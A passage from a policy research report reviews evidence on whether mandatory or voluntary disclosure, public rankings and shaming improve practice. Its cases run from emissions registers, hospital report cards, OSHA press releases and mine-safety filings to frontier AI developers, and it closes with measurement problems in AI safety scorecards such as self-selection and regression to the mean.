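Fracking had made natural gas cheap in the United States, which gave factories a separate reason to switch from dirtier fuels. Tomar adjusted for regional gas prices and for trends within each industry, which addresses much of this concern, but prices may not fully reflect access to gas. Canadian facilities also made up only about a tenth of the sample.

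### What separates the two registers

| | Department of Energy register | EPA programme | HAIP framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Volunteers | Facilities above a set level of emissions | Volunteers |
| What do they report? | The whole company or chosen projects | Tons of each gas, often for each furnace or boiler | Descriptions of governance, with some tick-boxes since 2026 |
| Who chooses the baseline? | The company | Nobody, because facilities report yearly totals | No baseline |
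| Who checks? | No independent certification | The EPA runs electronic checks and can impose fines | OECD staff check that the filing is complete |
| Measured effect on practice | None on electricity companies' carbon intensity; a small saving in electricity at manufacturers | Emissions about 8% lower | Nobody has measured one |

If reporting is compulsory, a company with high emissions cannot stay out, and no company can leave once its figures look bad. Managers can also compare their company with the whole industry instead of only with volunteers, who may be the wrong comparison group.

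Standard units make it possible to compare companies' emissions, because a ton of carbon dioxide is the same whichever furnace it comes from. A rival can't learn much from a project's savings when the company measures them against its own forecast. AI governance disclosures are no easier to compare than those savings, since HAIP reports rarely give error rates or test scores.

Verification differs less than one might expect, because facilities certify their own reports to the EPA and no outside auditor has to approve them. The agency's software checks for errors, and staff may question odd figures. Violations can be fined up to $37,500 a day, but as of Tomar's paper the EPA had never taken enforcement action under the programme. Modest checking may be enough when the law requires a precise number, though we can't tell how accurate the reports would be without the threat of a fine.

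The two registers differed in all these ways at once, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. Part of the contrast may also come from the industries studied. Kim and Lyon studied electricity companies, while Tomar left out power plants because they already had to report in detail.

Requiring companies to disclose their emissions does not guarantee that they will reduce them. *Different rays of sunlight* (Matisoff, 2013) studied state laws that required companies to report carbon emissions, and found no effect on power plants' emissions, carbon intensity or output. An earlier version, *Which Type of Sunlight is the Best Disinfectant?* (Matisoff, 2011), notes that some of the data had to be requested from state energy offices and could be incomplete, so few plant managers would have found it easy to compare themselves with their peers.

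### CDP's climate questionnaire

CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, is a non-profit that asks companies, on behalf of investors, about their emissions and climate policies. Like the HAIP framework, its questionnaire is voluntary and asks about management as well as results. But CDP also gives companies letter grades, so studies covering recent years cannot separate the effect of answering from the effect of being graded.

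The largest study, Cohen, Kadach and Ormazabal's *Institutional Investors, Climate Disclosure, and Carbon Emissions* (2023), found that companies' emissions tended to fall after they started answering CDP. It covered more than 7,000 listed companies in 51 countries between 2003 and 2020. The fall also appeared when the researchers matched companies that had just started answering with similar companies. Companies were more likely to answer when investors who supported CDP owned more of their shares.

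Investors seem to have used the answers. After companies with very high emissions disclosed to CDP, investors were more likely to raise the subject with them and held fewer of their shares. This fits the theory that disclosure works when someone outside the company acts on it. However, a company that has already approved a cleaner factory has a reason to start answering, because it expects its emissions to fall. Matching companies on past emissions won't account for a plan that hasn't yet affected those emissions.

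Studies of narrower groups are less encouraging. Matisoff's 2013 paper compared power plants whose owners answered CDP's questionnaire with matched plants and found no effect on emissions or carbon intensity, although a 2011 draft had found lower carbon intensity among participants. Power companies already save money by burning less fuel, so the questionnaire may add little incentive.

The most relevant study for AI may be *Are corporate carbon management practices reducing corporate carbon emissions?* (Doda, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2015). They tested whether the management practices that companies reported to CDP in 2009 and 2010 were associated with lower emissions, and found "little compelling evidence" that they were. They suggest that companies may have reported inconsistently, that the practices may have needed more time to work, or that the practices may not have been aimed closely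 enough at emissions to reduce them.

The third possibility is a problem for AICDI and other schemes that count governance policies. A company could follow its published policy faithfully and get no safer, for example because its AI committee meets every month but never sees the results of safety tests. With carbon, researchers could detect this kind of failure by looking at emissions, but AI governance has no equivalent total.

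*Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?* (2022) covers large American companies in the S&P 500 index. Total emissions rose at companies that reported carbon management practices but had no outside audit of their figures. Companies in consumer industries disclosed a lot whether their emissions were high or low, perhaps because customers would see the disclosure but not the emissions. However, basic disclosure was associated with greater carbon efficiency on one measure.

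Participants were fairly positive. According to UCLA Anderson Review, 15 of 31 companies that answered a survey said they now found more opportunities to cut emissions than when they first reported to CDP, while seven found fewer. This is a more specific benefit than the better coordination that HAIP interviewees praised, since engineers can act on an opportunity to cut emissions. But it doesn't show how many of the opportunities companies took, and 37% said the main benefit was to their brand and reputation.

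### The Workforce Disclosure Initiative

The Workforce Disclosure Initiative (WDI) surveys companies about how they treat their own workers and those in their supply chains. The British campaign group ShareAction started it in 2016 with investor backing. According to ShareAction's *Workforce Disclosure Initiative*, the initiative moved in February 2024 to the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which also runs AICDI. By then the coalition behind it had 50 institutions with $9 trillion under management.

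The survey has gradually begun comparing companies. After the 2018 round, its staff gave participants and investors private scorecards showing how complete each company's answers were compared with its peers'. Mackenzie, who managed relations with the companies, wrote that the scorecards were not public "at this stage". In 2020 the initiative introduced awards. ShareAction's *Workforce Disclosure Initiative Awards 2022* announced that the initiative was publishing individual scores for the top 10% of companies for the first time.

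Naming only the best performers addresses the HAIP participants' main fear, because companies with poor scores stay anonymous. But the awards are based on how much information a company provides, so one that fully details its high staff turnover and unsafe suppliers can beat one that treats workers well but answers only half the questions. This is a reasonable way to encourage disclosure, provided nobody mistakes an award for a judgement on working conditions.

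ShareAction's *Workforce Disclosure in 2021* claims that companies that have reported for longer have better practices. Its main evidence is that 16% of companies answering for the fifth time had found forced labour, modern slavery or human trafficking in their supply chains, compared with 8% of those answering for the first time.

A company that reports finding more forced labour may be looking harder, which would be an improvement in practice. Or it may have gained more suppliers in risky countries, or become more willing to admit what it finds. The survey figures alone don't show which of these explains the increase.

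Selection could produce the whole difference. Suppose 100 companies join, and eight of them inspect their suppliers well enough to find forced labour. Over the next four years, 50 companies with weaker inspections leave. All eight careful companies stay, so their share doubles from 8% to 16% even though no company has changed its practices.

The initiative could test its claim by following the same companies from their first survey to their fifth and finding out what happened at the companies that left. AICDI will face the same problem when it has several rounds of data.

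### Confidential reports of aviation incidents

Advocates of non-punitive disclosure often cite aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an air traffic control instruction. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

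The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report safety incidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before they add a report to the public database. They also send warnings about urgent hazards to people who can fix them.

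People who file reports also get limited immunity. If a pilot accidentally flies through an assigned altitude and files a report within ten days, the FAA will normally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, though it can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

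Monthly reports have grown from a few hundred in the early years to several thousand. Confidentiality and immunity give people a reason to file, but electronic forms and the airlines' own reporting programmes have also added to the total. Nobody knows what share of incidents people report, so the count can't show whether flying has become more or less dangerous.

The effect on safety is even harder to isolate. Airline accidents have become much rarer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved greatly. The system was open to the whole American industry from the start, so there is no similar group of pilots without it to compare against. The authorities have learned of confusing charts and faulty equipment from individual reports, so the system clearly supplies useful information, though nobody can say how many accidents it has prevented.

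Incident reports come from individuals who saw a particular event, often before a manager or lawyer has approved the wording. They describe what went wrong at a certain point in a flight, whereas a governance report usually describes how a company intends to handle such problems in general. The public never learns who filed an incident report, while the HAIP framework exists partly so that companies can take credit for filing.

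The immunity works because the FAA can punish pilots, and a pilot who doesn't file a report risks a suspension that filing might have avoided. A company gives up no such protection when it declines to answer the HAIP questionnaire. The closest equivalent in AI would let an engineer tell an independent body that a safety test had been skipped before a release. The engineer would be protected from dismissal, and the company's name would be removed before publication.

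## Trials and natural experiments with published grades and shaming

In 2001 an employers' group in Wisconsin published a ranked report on local hospitals. Researchers sent private reports to some of the state's other hospitals and nothing to the rest. The ranked hospitals did more to fix their problems than the others. But in a randomised trial in Canada, a public report card made little measurable difference to most of the care it covered. Publicity about workplace dangers seems to have prevented injuries, even without a ranking. Published grades have also done harm, for example by giving surgeons a reason to turn away very sick patients. Nobody has tried anything like the Wisconsin experiment with AI companies.

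### Public, private and no reports in Wisconsin

The employers' group, the Alliance, buys health care for its members' staff. Its report, *QualityCounts*, compared deaths and complications at 24 hospitals and rated each hospital better than expected, as expected or worse than expected in areas such as maternity and cardiac care. It listed the best hospitals first and highlighted them with a band of colour. The Alliance distributed the report with the Madison newspaper, and some employers posted it to their employees' homes.

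In *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) used Wisconsin's other 98 general hospitals as a comparison, randomly assigning them to receive either a private report on their own results or no report. About nine months later, they asked managers at all three groups of hospitals what they were doing to improve care. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) then checked patients' results over two years.

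| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maternity improvement activities under way, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Cardiac improvement activities under way, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with poor maternity scores that were working to reduce haemorrhage | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Hospitals with poor maternity scores that still had them two years later | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Almost two-thirds of 12 |

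Haemorrhage after childbirth was a major cause of the poor maternity scores. Hospitals with a private report knew as much about their own maternity results as those in the public report but were far less likely to act on them. But the numbers are small, since the 88% figure represents seven of eight hospitals.

The last row of the table also shows that more than a third of the poor performers that received no report improved anyway. Without comparison groups, the researchers would have credited publicity with all seven improvements among the eight hospitals in the public report, when two or three of those hospitals would probably have improved without it.

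Hibbard and colleagues got a less clear result when they reanalyzed the same data, adjusting for hospital size and for differences in how much the scores varied. In this analysis, hospitals with private reports had improved about as much as those in the public report, and both groups had improved more than hospitals with no report. One large hospital in the public report, which had got worse, accounted for most of the discrepancy between the two analyses. When the researchers excluded it, the public group had again improved more than the private group. But they excluded it after seeing the results, so this is weaker evidence than a planned exclusion would have been.

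The study's main weakness is that the 24 publicly ranked hospitals were those in the Alliance's area rather than a randomly assigned group. The three groups had similar sizes and scores at the start, but the Alliance had already been pressing its local hospitals to improve, which may have made them more responsive. The public report also gave hospitals more information about their rivals than the private one did, so the study can't separate the effect of publicity from that of being ranked or of seeing how others had done.

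Fear of losing patients does not seem to have driven the improvement. Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays and found no shift towards the better hospitals. Most local doctors practised at only one hospital, so patients who wanted to switch usually had to change doctor too. Managers of poorly rated hospitals expected the report to damage their public image, with some reason. Before publication, 40% of the people surveyed could correctly name a lower-rated hospital. Just afterwards, 63% of those who had come across the report could, though two years later the figure had fallen to 46%.

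Managers of hospitals in the public report were also the most critical of it. They rated the validity of its data at 2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6 among managers who had received private reports, and those whose hospitals had the worst maternity scores were the most negative. Some companies likewise objected when academics in Tokyo proposed ranking their HAIP reports. The Wisconsin hospitals responded even though they disliked being ranked. But they could not withdraw, because the Alliance had taken their results from state records, whereas a company can stop filing HAIP reports.

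### A randomised trial in Ontario

Tu, Donovan and colleagues (2009), in *Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care*, avoided the main weakness of the Wisconsin study by randomly choosing which hospitals' results to publish first. All 86 eligible hospital groups in Ontario agreed to take part. The researchers published a report card on 44 of them in January 2004 and on the other 42 in September 2005. In between, they measured how both sets treated patients with heart attacks and heart failure.

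The report card used 12 measures for heart attacks, such as whether patients received aspirin within six hours, and six for heart failure. Nurses employed by the researchers collected the data from patients' charts, because hospitals had manipulated their figures in some earlier report cards. The January release led to 103 television, radio and newspaper stories, which reached an estimated 12 million people.

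Publishing the report card early made little difference to the main results. Hospitals in the early group provided 65.6% of the recommended heart attack care in the follow-up period, up from 57.4% before the report card. The late group also improved, from 56.5% to 63.6%. After adjustment, the early group's advantage was 1.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from 2.2 points worse to 5.1 points better. For heart failure, the advantage was 0.6 points, with a range from 4.5 points worse to 5.7 points better. Only two of the 18 individual measures improved significantly more in the early group.

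A report card can easily get credit for a general trend. Ten hospitals in the early group said they had begun to let emergency doctors give clot-dissolving drugs without consulting a specialist, which is a real change in practice because it gives those doctors new authority to decide. But the share of treated patients for whom an emergency doctor made this decision rose in both groups, from 64% to 84% in the early group and from 69% to 86% in the late group.

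Deaths are harder to interpret. The 30-day death rate for heart attack patients was 2.5 percentage points lower in the early group than in the late group. If publication caused the difference, it saved one life for every 40 patients, a very large benefit. Tu and colleagues suggest that many small local reforms may have added up, but they accept that chance could explain the result. The plausible range ran from 0.1 to 4.9 points, and deaths were one of many secondary outcomes tested. The result shouldn't be dismissed, but it is weak evidence because care in the early group had hardly changed relative to the late group.

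### Why the two studies disagree

The studies agree more than their main findings suggest. In Ontario, 73% of the early hospitals said they had started at least one project on heart attack care in response to the report card, compared with 47% of the late ones. The Wisconsin managers gave similar answers after nine months. If Tu and colleagues had relied only on the survey, they would have reported a success. This is a concern for people who run disclosure schemes for AI companies, since most of their evidence so far is what companies say they have done.

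The 47% is also evidence of a problem with the comparison. Hospitals in the late group had seen the news coverage, and some began to improve before their own results came out. A trial that compares the two groups will miss any effect that publicity has on both.

The two studies also looked for improvement in different places. The strongest Wisconsin result comes from eight hospitals that shared an obvious problem, poor scores in the same area. Tu and colleagues averaged many measures across all hospitals. A hospital that sped up its slowest treatment would have barely moved that average, and the hospitals chose different things to fix.

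Timing probably mattered as well. The Ontario report card covered patients treated between April 1999 and March 2001, so a manager could reasonably reply in 2004 that the hospital had changed since then. The follow-up year began less than three months after publication, which left little time for new procedures to take effect. The Wisconsin researchers followed patients for two years.

Finally, the difference may come from the Alliance, whose members pay for treatment at these hospitals. That may have given managers a reason to respond besides the report itself. But when Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) studied eleven American communities where employers had created hospital report cards, they found that some prompted improvement while others had less effect. Where the report cards had less effect, employers and hospitals had often argued over what to measure, how to measure it and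 whether to publish the results.

We trust the Canadian result more as an estimate of a single report card's effect on the average hospital, because that study used random assignment. The Wisconsin study is better evidence about the worst performers.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) publicises individual employers it has caught breaking safety rules, whereas both report cards covered every hospital in a group. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others. It sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications.

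Johnson (2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment in *Regulation by Shaming*. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably not much more dangerous than one with a $39,000 penalty, but it is much more likely to appear in the local paper. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers had no reason to aim for a penalty just below it. Johnson then looked at nearby workplaces in the same sector, whose managers were likely to have read the story.

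After OSHA issued a press release about a workplace's penalty, it found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces within five kilometres. According to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. A press release about a neighbour's penalty therefore seems to have reduced violations more than an inspection of the workplace itself. Slides by Johnson (2022) show smaller effects up to 50 kilometres away.

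Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. This estimate depends heavily on how it is calculated. In a draft of the same paper, Johnson (2017) gave the number as "at least 40", which he called conservative. Either number would make press releases a very efficient tool for an agency that, together with its state counterparts, inspects less than 1% of workplaces each year.

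One weakness is that OSHA finds violations only where it inspects. If a press release changed which workplaces OSHA visited, perhaps because more workers complained, the average number of violations per inspection could change even if no employer had become safer. Johnson examines this problem in an appendix. Inspections triggered by deaths or other very serious accidents became rarer among neighbouring workplaces after a press release, so the improvement was probably real.

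Johnson found that employers improved only in areas with strong unions. He thinks that workers there used the news to demand safer conditions and that employers acted early to avoid such demands. If the stories had worked only by reminding managers that OSHA could fine them, employers in areas with weak unions should have improved too, because they faced the same fines. Areas with strong unions may differ in other ways, however, and Johnson reports in his slides that the press releases also had more effect where local newspapers were healthy.

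Most accounts of shaming in AI focus on the company that was named. If AI developers behave like American employers, the larger effect could be on its competitors. For instance, when Google was criticised for releasing a model without its safety document, the main effect might have been that another developer finished its own document on time. Nobody has measured this, and unlike OSHA, the campaigners who criticise AI developers can't inspect or fine the next company.

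Few AI researchers belong to a union, but those with rare skills can threaten to leave, which may give them similar leverage. OpenAI's reversal on departing employees' equity fits this, since the policy affected staff directly and some of them were willing to speak out.

### Mine-safety records that were already public

The most useful study for repositories concerns a government website that few people visited. Since 2000, the US Mine Safety and Health Administration has published its inspectors' findings online, usually within a day. In November 2015, its site ranked about 54,500th among American websites. To learn how safely a large company ran its mines, readers also had to work out which mines it owned, often through subsidiaries.

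In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section to the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial regulation law. It required companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mostly those with publicly traded shares, to include their mines' safety records in those reports. They also had to file a separate notice within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger. Investors could already look up almost all of this information, and the law did not grade or rank anyone.

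Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with 23,533 mines whose owners did not, from 2002 to 2013. Citations for breaking safety rules fell by 11% and injuries by 13% in the first group relative to the second.

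A fall in citations alone would have been ambiguous, because inspectors might have become reluctant to record serious violations once they knew these would appear in financial reports. They would then probably have recorded more minor violations instead, which companies did not have to report, but Christensen and colleagues found no such increase. The injury figures are better evidence because companies had to report deaths to investors but not other injuries, so hiding those injuries would not have improved their published record.

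The mines also became less productive, at a labour cost equal to about 0.9% of revenue. This suggests that they had changed how they worked, because rewriting a safety policy alone would not have slowed production.

The disaster itself may have frightened large, listed companies more than small private ones, which could explain the difference between them. This is less likely because the two groups had followed similar trends from 2000 until the law passed, and had reacted alike in 2006, when another series of deaths led to a safety law that covered every mine. It remains possible, though, because the 2010 disaster was larger.

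Investors reacted to the filings. A company's share price fell by 0.41% on average after a notice of imminent danger, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, particularly funds that advertise socially responsible investment. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual fund ownership fell more than twice as much when a company reported the danger in a filing as when the news appeared only on the regulator's website. Another possible cause is that senior executives had to sign the financial reports every quarter, so somebody had to show them the safety record.

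This is the best evidence in these studies that publication without a ranking can change practice. It also suggests that a neglected repository could still be useful, since HAIP reports might have more influence in documents that investors or senior managers already read than they do on the OECD's website. But an inspector had found and recorded each violation at the mines. HAIP reports contain companies' own descriptions of their risk management, which give investors much less to react to wherever they appear.

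### Companies with poor environmental ratings

Ratings of companies' social and environmental records are a closer parallel to AI scorecards, because they are produced by private organisations that have no power to punish companies. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied environmental ratings by KLD, an American agency that advised investors. KLD had expanded its coverage, so many companies received their first rating for a reason unrelated to their conduct. An earlier version, *Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007), covered more than 650 companies.

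Companies with poor first ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did. Those that could improve cheaply improved the most, as Chatterji and Toffel had expected. Boston College's *How firms respond to being rated* reports that companies in highly regulated industries were also more likely to improve. These companies may have expected a bad rating to attract a regulator's attention.

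The expansion of KLD's list explains why a company was rated, but not why its rating was poor. A company that polluted unusually heavily one year might get a poor rating and then return to normal even if the rating had no effect. This regression to the mean is a particular danger in any study that looks for improvement at the bottom of a ranking. But there is less reason to expect it to be concentrated in companies that could improve cheaply, so the rating probably had some effect.

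Praise may have had the opposite effect. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings in the early 1990s, which found that companies performed worse after receiving a favourable one. Managers could have treated a good rating as permission to spend money elsewhere, or the decline could be regression to the mean. Anthropic may be an example in the FLI Index, since it dropped two practices that the panel had praised and remained in first place.

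Companies also seem to respond to other companies' ratings. Chicago Booth reports that Sharkey and Bromley followed toxic emissions at companies that KLD added to its list between 2001 and 2004 and at companies that stayed unrated. Companies responded to being rated whatever their rating was, and both rated and unrated companies changed when more of their peers were rated. This fits Johnson's finding that publicity affects companies nobody has named. Unrated companies are therefore an imperfect comparison group, because they may be reacting to their peers' ratings.

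### Restaurant hygiene grades

For many years, the standard example of successful grading was Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene scheme. In 1998 the county began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their last inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene when choosing where to eat, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illness. They concluded that restaurants must have become cleaner, because customers' move to cleaner restaurants could not fully explain the drop in illness.

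The rise in inspection scores is the least convincing of these results. Christensen and colleagues point out that Jin and Leslie themselves reported that inspectors became more likely to give scores just above the line for a better grade once they knew customers would see it. An inspector who doesn't want to hurt a restaurant's business over one point can raise its grade even if the kitchen is no cleaner. The case for the cards therefore rested on the hospital figures, which inspectors couldn't influence.

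Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader challenged those figures in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and found a 20% fall in hospital admissions for these illnesses. Using more complete data, Ho and colleagues found that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California shortly before the grades began, and that illness fell as the outbreak ended. They found a similar apparent effect when they ran the same test on neighbouring southern counties that had not changed their grading.

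So the hospital data no longer support the claim that the grades made food safer. Ho and colleagues did not show that grades have no effect on hygiene, and some restaurants very likely made improvements to get an A. But the reversal is a reason for caution about much weaker evidence elsewhere. Los Angeles had a clear starting date, a measurable health outcome and the rest of a large state for comparison, and careful researchers still mistook a coincidence for an effect of the grades for 16 years.

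### What grades did to surgeons and law schools

Publicity can improve the published number and still leave people worse off. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that the adjustment misses.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% are likely to die, and ten very sick ones, of whom 20% are. We would expect 3.8 deaths in 100 operations. If the risk adjustment does not account for how sick the ten are, the surgeon can cut the published death rate from 3.8% to 2% without any change in skill, by declining to operate on them. Some of those ten may have needed the operation most.

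Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found evidence that this happened. They used national records of elderly Americans with heart disease to compare the two states with others. They looked at everyone who had a heart attack, including people who never had surgery, so that surgeons could not improve the results by turning patients away. After the report cards, surgery shifted towards healthier patients. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, but overall, treatment cost more and health outcomes were worse, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues limited this conclusion to the short run, since hospitals and the states' adjustments could both improve with time.

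AI developers can avoid hard cases too, by not testing a worrying capability or by putting forward their best-documented model. The riskiest system might then get less scrutiny than before.

Law schools show how organisations respond when a ranking matters to them. Espeland and Sauder (2007), in *Rankings and Reactivity*, interviewed people at American law schools about the annual *U.S. News & World Report* ranking. The ranking rewarded schools for students' entrance test scores, so schools moved money into scholarships for high-scoring applicants. Some placed weaker applicants in part-time courses, whose students the ranking did not count. Others gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs, which raised the share of graduates in work.

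Schools changed whom they admitted and how they spent their budgets, so a ranking can clearly alter internal practice. But the formula increasingly determined these changes, rather than the schools' own judgement of what made a good legal education. The multitask argument predicts this problem, which here affected a whole profession.

The World Benchmarking Alliance's rankings of technology companies seem to have created far less pressure than the law school ranking. Law school applicants consult the ranking when they decide where to go, and many schools' scores are so close that a small change in one figure can move a school several places. An AI developer's customers rarely choose a model by its safety grade, which probably makes AI scorecards both less effective and less harmful than the law school ranking. If a large buyer began to require a minimum grade, the scorecards' benefits and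 developers' attempts to game them would probably both grow.

### When publicity worked, and whether AI developers are similar

Hibbard and colleagues thought the Wisconsin result depended on three conditions: wide distribution, an expectation of further reports, and a format that makes the best and worst performers obvious. The Alliance never published a second edition, so the expectation of one may have been enough. The other studies suggest several more conditions.

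| Condition | Evidence | Does it hold for AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| People who matter to the company see the information | Mine owners responded when safety records reached investors; press releases did more where local papers were strong | Partly. The press covers scorecards and missed promises, but few people read repositories |
| Readers can easily tell who did badly | Wisconsin's report listed hospitals in order of performance | Yes for scorecards and shaming, no for repositories |
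| The company expects another round | Wisconsin hospitals expected a second report | Yes for the FLI Index, which appears regularly |
| Somebody can make a bad result costly | Employers improved after press releases only where unions were strong | Partly. Staff and business customers have leverage, but people outside the company who bear the risk have little |
| Outsiders produce the information | Inspectors recorded the violations at mines and other workplaces | Rarely. Outsiders can test released models, but most grades rely on companies' documents |
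| The failing is specific and the company can fix it | Wisconsin's poor performers worked on haemorrhage; companies that could improve cheaply responded most to poor ratings | Yes for a missing document or a measurable fault in a model, no for a promise to pause while rivals continue |
| Companies can't improve the result by avoiding hard cases | Bypass surgeons could, and sicker patients suffered | Mostly not. Developers choose many of their own tests |

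These conditions do not guarantee improvement. The Ontario report card had independent data and heavy press coverage but did not improve its main measures. Nobody has varied the conditions one at a time, and some may substitute for others. Mine safety improved after the filings without a ranking, and the Wisconsin hospitals improved without having lost patients.

No current AI scheme meets all the conditions. An outside test of a released model, like the Gender Shades audit, comes closest, because the company can't write its own result and knows what it has to fix. But AI has no counterpart to the mine inspector, no one who can go inside a company and record that it shortened its testing before a release.

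## Why the effect is hard to measure, and designs that could measure it

Nobody can reliably measure how a scorecard affects the companies developing the most advanced AI, because there are so few of them and new laws are changing the same practices at the same time. AICDI covers 2,972 companies, enough for a proper experiment, but most of them only use AI. Better evidence about the leading developers would have to come from testing their models and from auditors with inside access to the companies.

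### Companies' reports can differ from what they do

For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has set itself a threshold, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. It plans to have better security and internal monitoring in place by then. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

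METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's best estimate was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez.

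Anyone who scored Anthropic on its August report would have relied on an underestimate without being able to know it. If the company then published a more accurate description, a later score would seem to show a sudden acceleration, even though the acceleration had begun months earlier.

Documents can also give the wrong impression of a safeguard. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on conversations with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this gap itself in the August report. A grader who credited the company for having filters would probably have done so both before and after it fixed the gap.

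### Companies choose which schemes to join

Of the nine developers in the 2026 FLI Index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have filed under the HAIP framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. They also have the three highest scores, averaging 2.32, compared with 0.75 for the other six. The same three already ranked highest in December 2024, two months before the OECD opened the framework, so their lead is weak evidence that filing makes a company much safer.

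A fairer test is whether the filers' lead grew. Among the six developers that FLI graded both times, the three that filed led the three that did not by 0.83 points in December 2024 and by 1.37 in July 2026. Filing could have caused the 0.54-point increase, but the companies that filed may have been improving faster anyway, and FLI substantially changed its method after the first edition. One of the three that did not file is Z.ai, which FLI notes is not based in a G7 country, so its absence may be weak evidence of how much it cares about safety.

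### The same companies are in every scheme

To measure a scheme's effect, a researcher needs companies that are not exposed to it or to anything similar. No leading developer meets this condition, because FLI grades all of them and the other schemes cover most of them.

Participating in one scheme can also raise a company's score in another. Half of FLI's ten indicators for information sharing record whether a company has joined or endorsed something, including the HAIP framework, the European Union's code of practice and FLI's own survey. If a developer filed a HAIP report and every reviewer responded by raising its information sharing grade from B- to B, its overall score would rise by 0.05 points, even though it had only described what it was already doing. That small increase would have been more than enough for OpenAI to keep its C+ in 2026.

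Companies also react to what happens to their rivals, as the Ontario hospitals did while they waited for their own report cards. If a developer improves its testing because FLI criticised a competitor, a comparison between the two will underestimate the effect of the criticism.

### Graders change their yardsticks

The 2025 edition of the Transparency Index showed that changes in its questions and companies had distorted its averages. The FLI Index has been steadier lately, but its reviewers' expectations may still have changed. For the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers a summary of new laws in California, New York and Illinois as a baseline. It told them to use their own judgement, but a reviewer who learns that a law now requires a published framework may be less impressed by a company that has one, and so give it a lower grade even though its practice hasn't changed.

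Scorecard publishers could check, with little extra work, whether their reviewers have become stricter between editions. They could take some of the evidence from the previous edition, remove the dates, mix it with the new evidence and ask the current reviewers to grade both. If the old evidence got lower grades than it did the first time, the difference would show how much stricter the reviewers had become. Removing every clue to the date would be difficult, though, because model names reveal it.

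### Low scorers tend to improve anyway

Any score depends partly on luck. A reviewer may misread a document, or a company may publish its safety plan a week after the deadline. A score's reliability is the share of the variation between companies' scores that reflects real, lasting differences. A reliability of 0.7 means that this share is 70%.

Suppose an index has a reliability of 0.7 and an average of 40, and a company scores 20. It is 20 points below average, but some of that is probably bad luck. We expect only 70% of the gap to remain next time:

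40 + 0.7 × (20 − 40) = 26.

The company gains six points with no change in practice. Likewise, a company that scored 60 should drop to 54. A campaign group that publicised the worst scores and then measured again would find an average improvement of six points, and might well credit its campaign. Regression to the mean could also explain some of the catching up that Technopolis interpreted as learning.

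The real reliability of the FLI Index is unknown, partly because FLI keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Researchers can deal with the problem without knowing the reliability by comparing companies with equally low scores and publicising only some of them. If that is impossible, the grader can score every company twice before publishing and use the second score as the starting point. In the example, the low scorer would start from about 26, and any later improvement would be easier to believe.

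### New laws arrived at the same time

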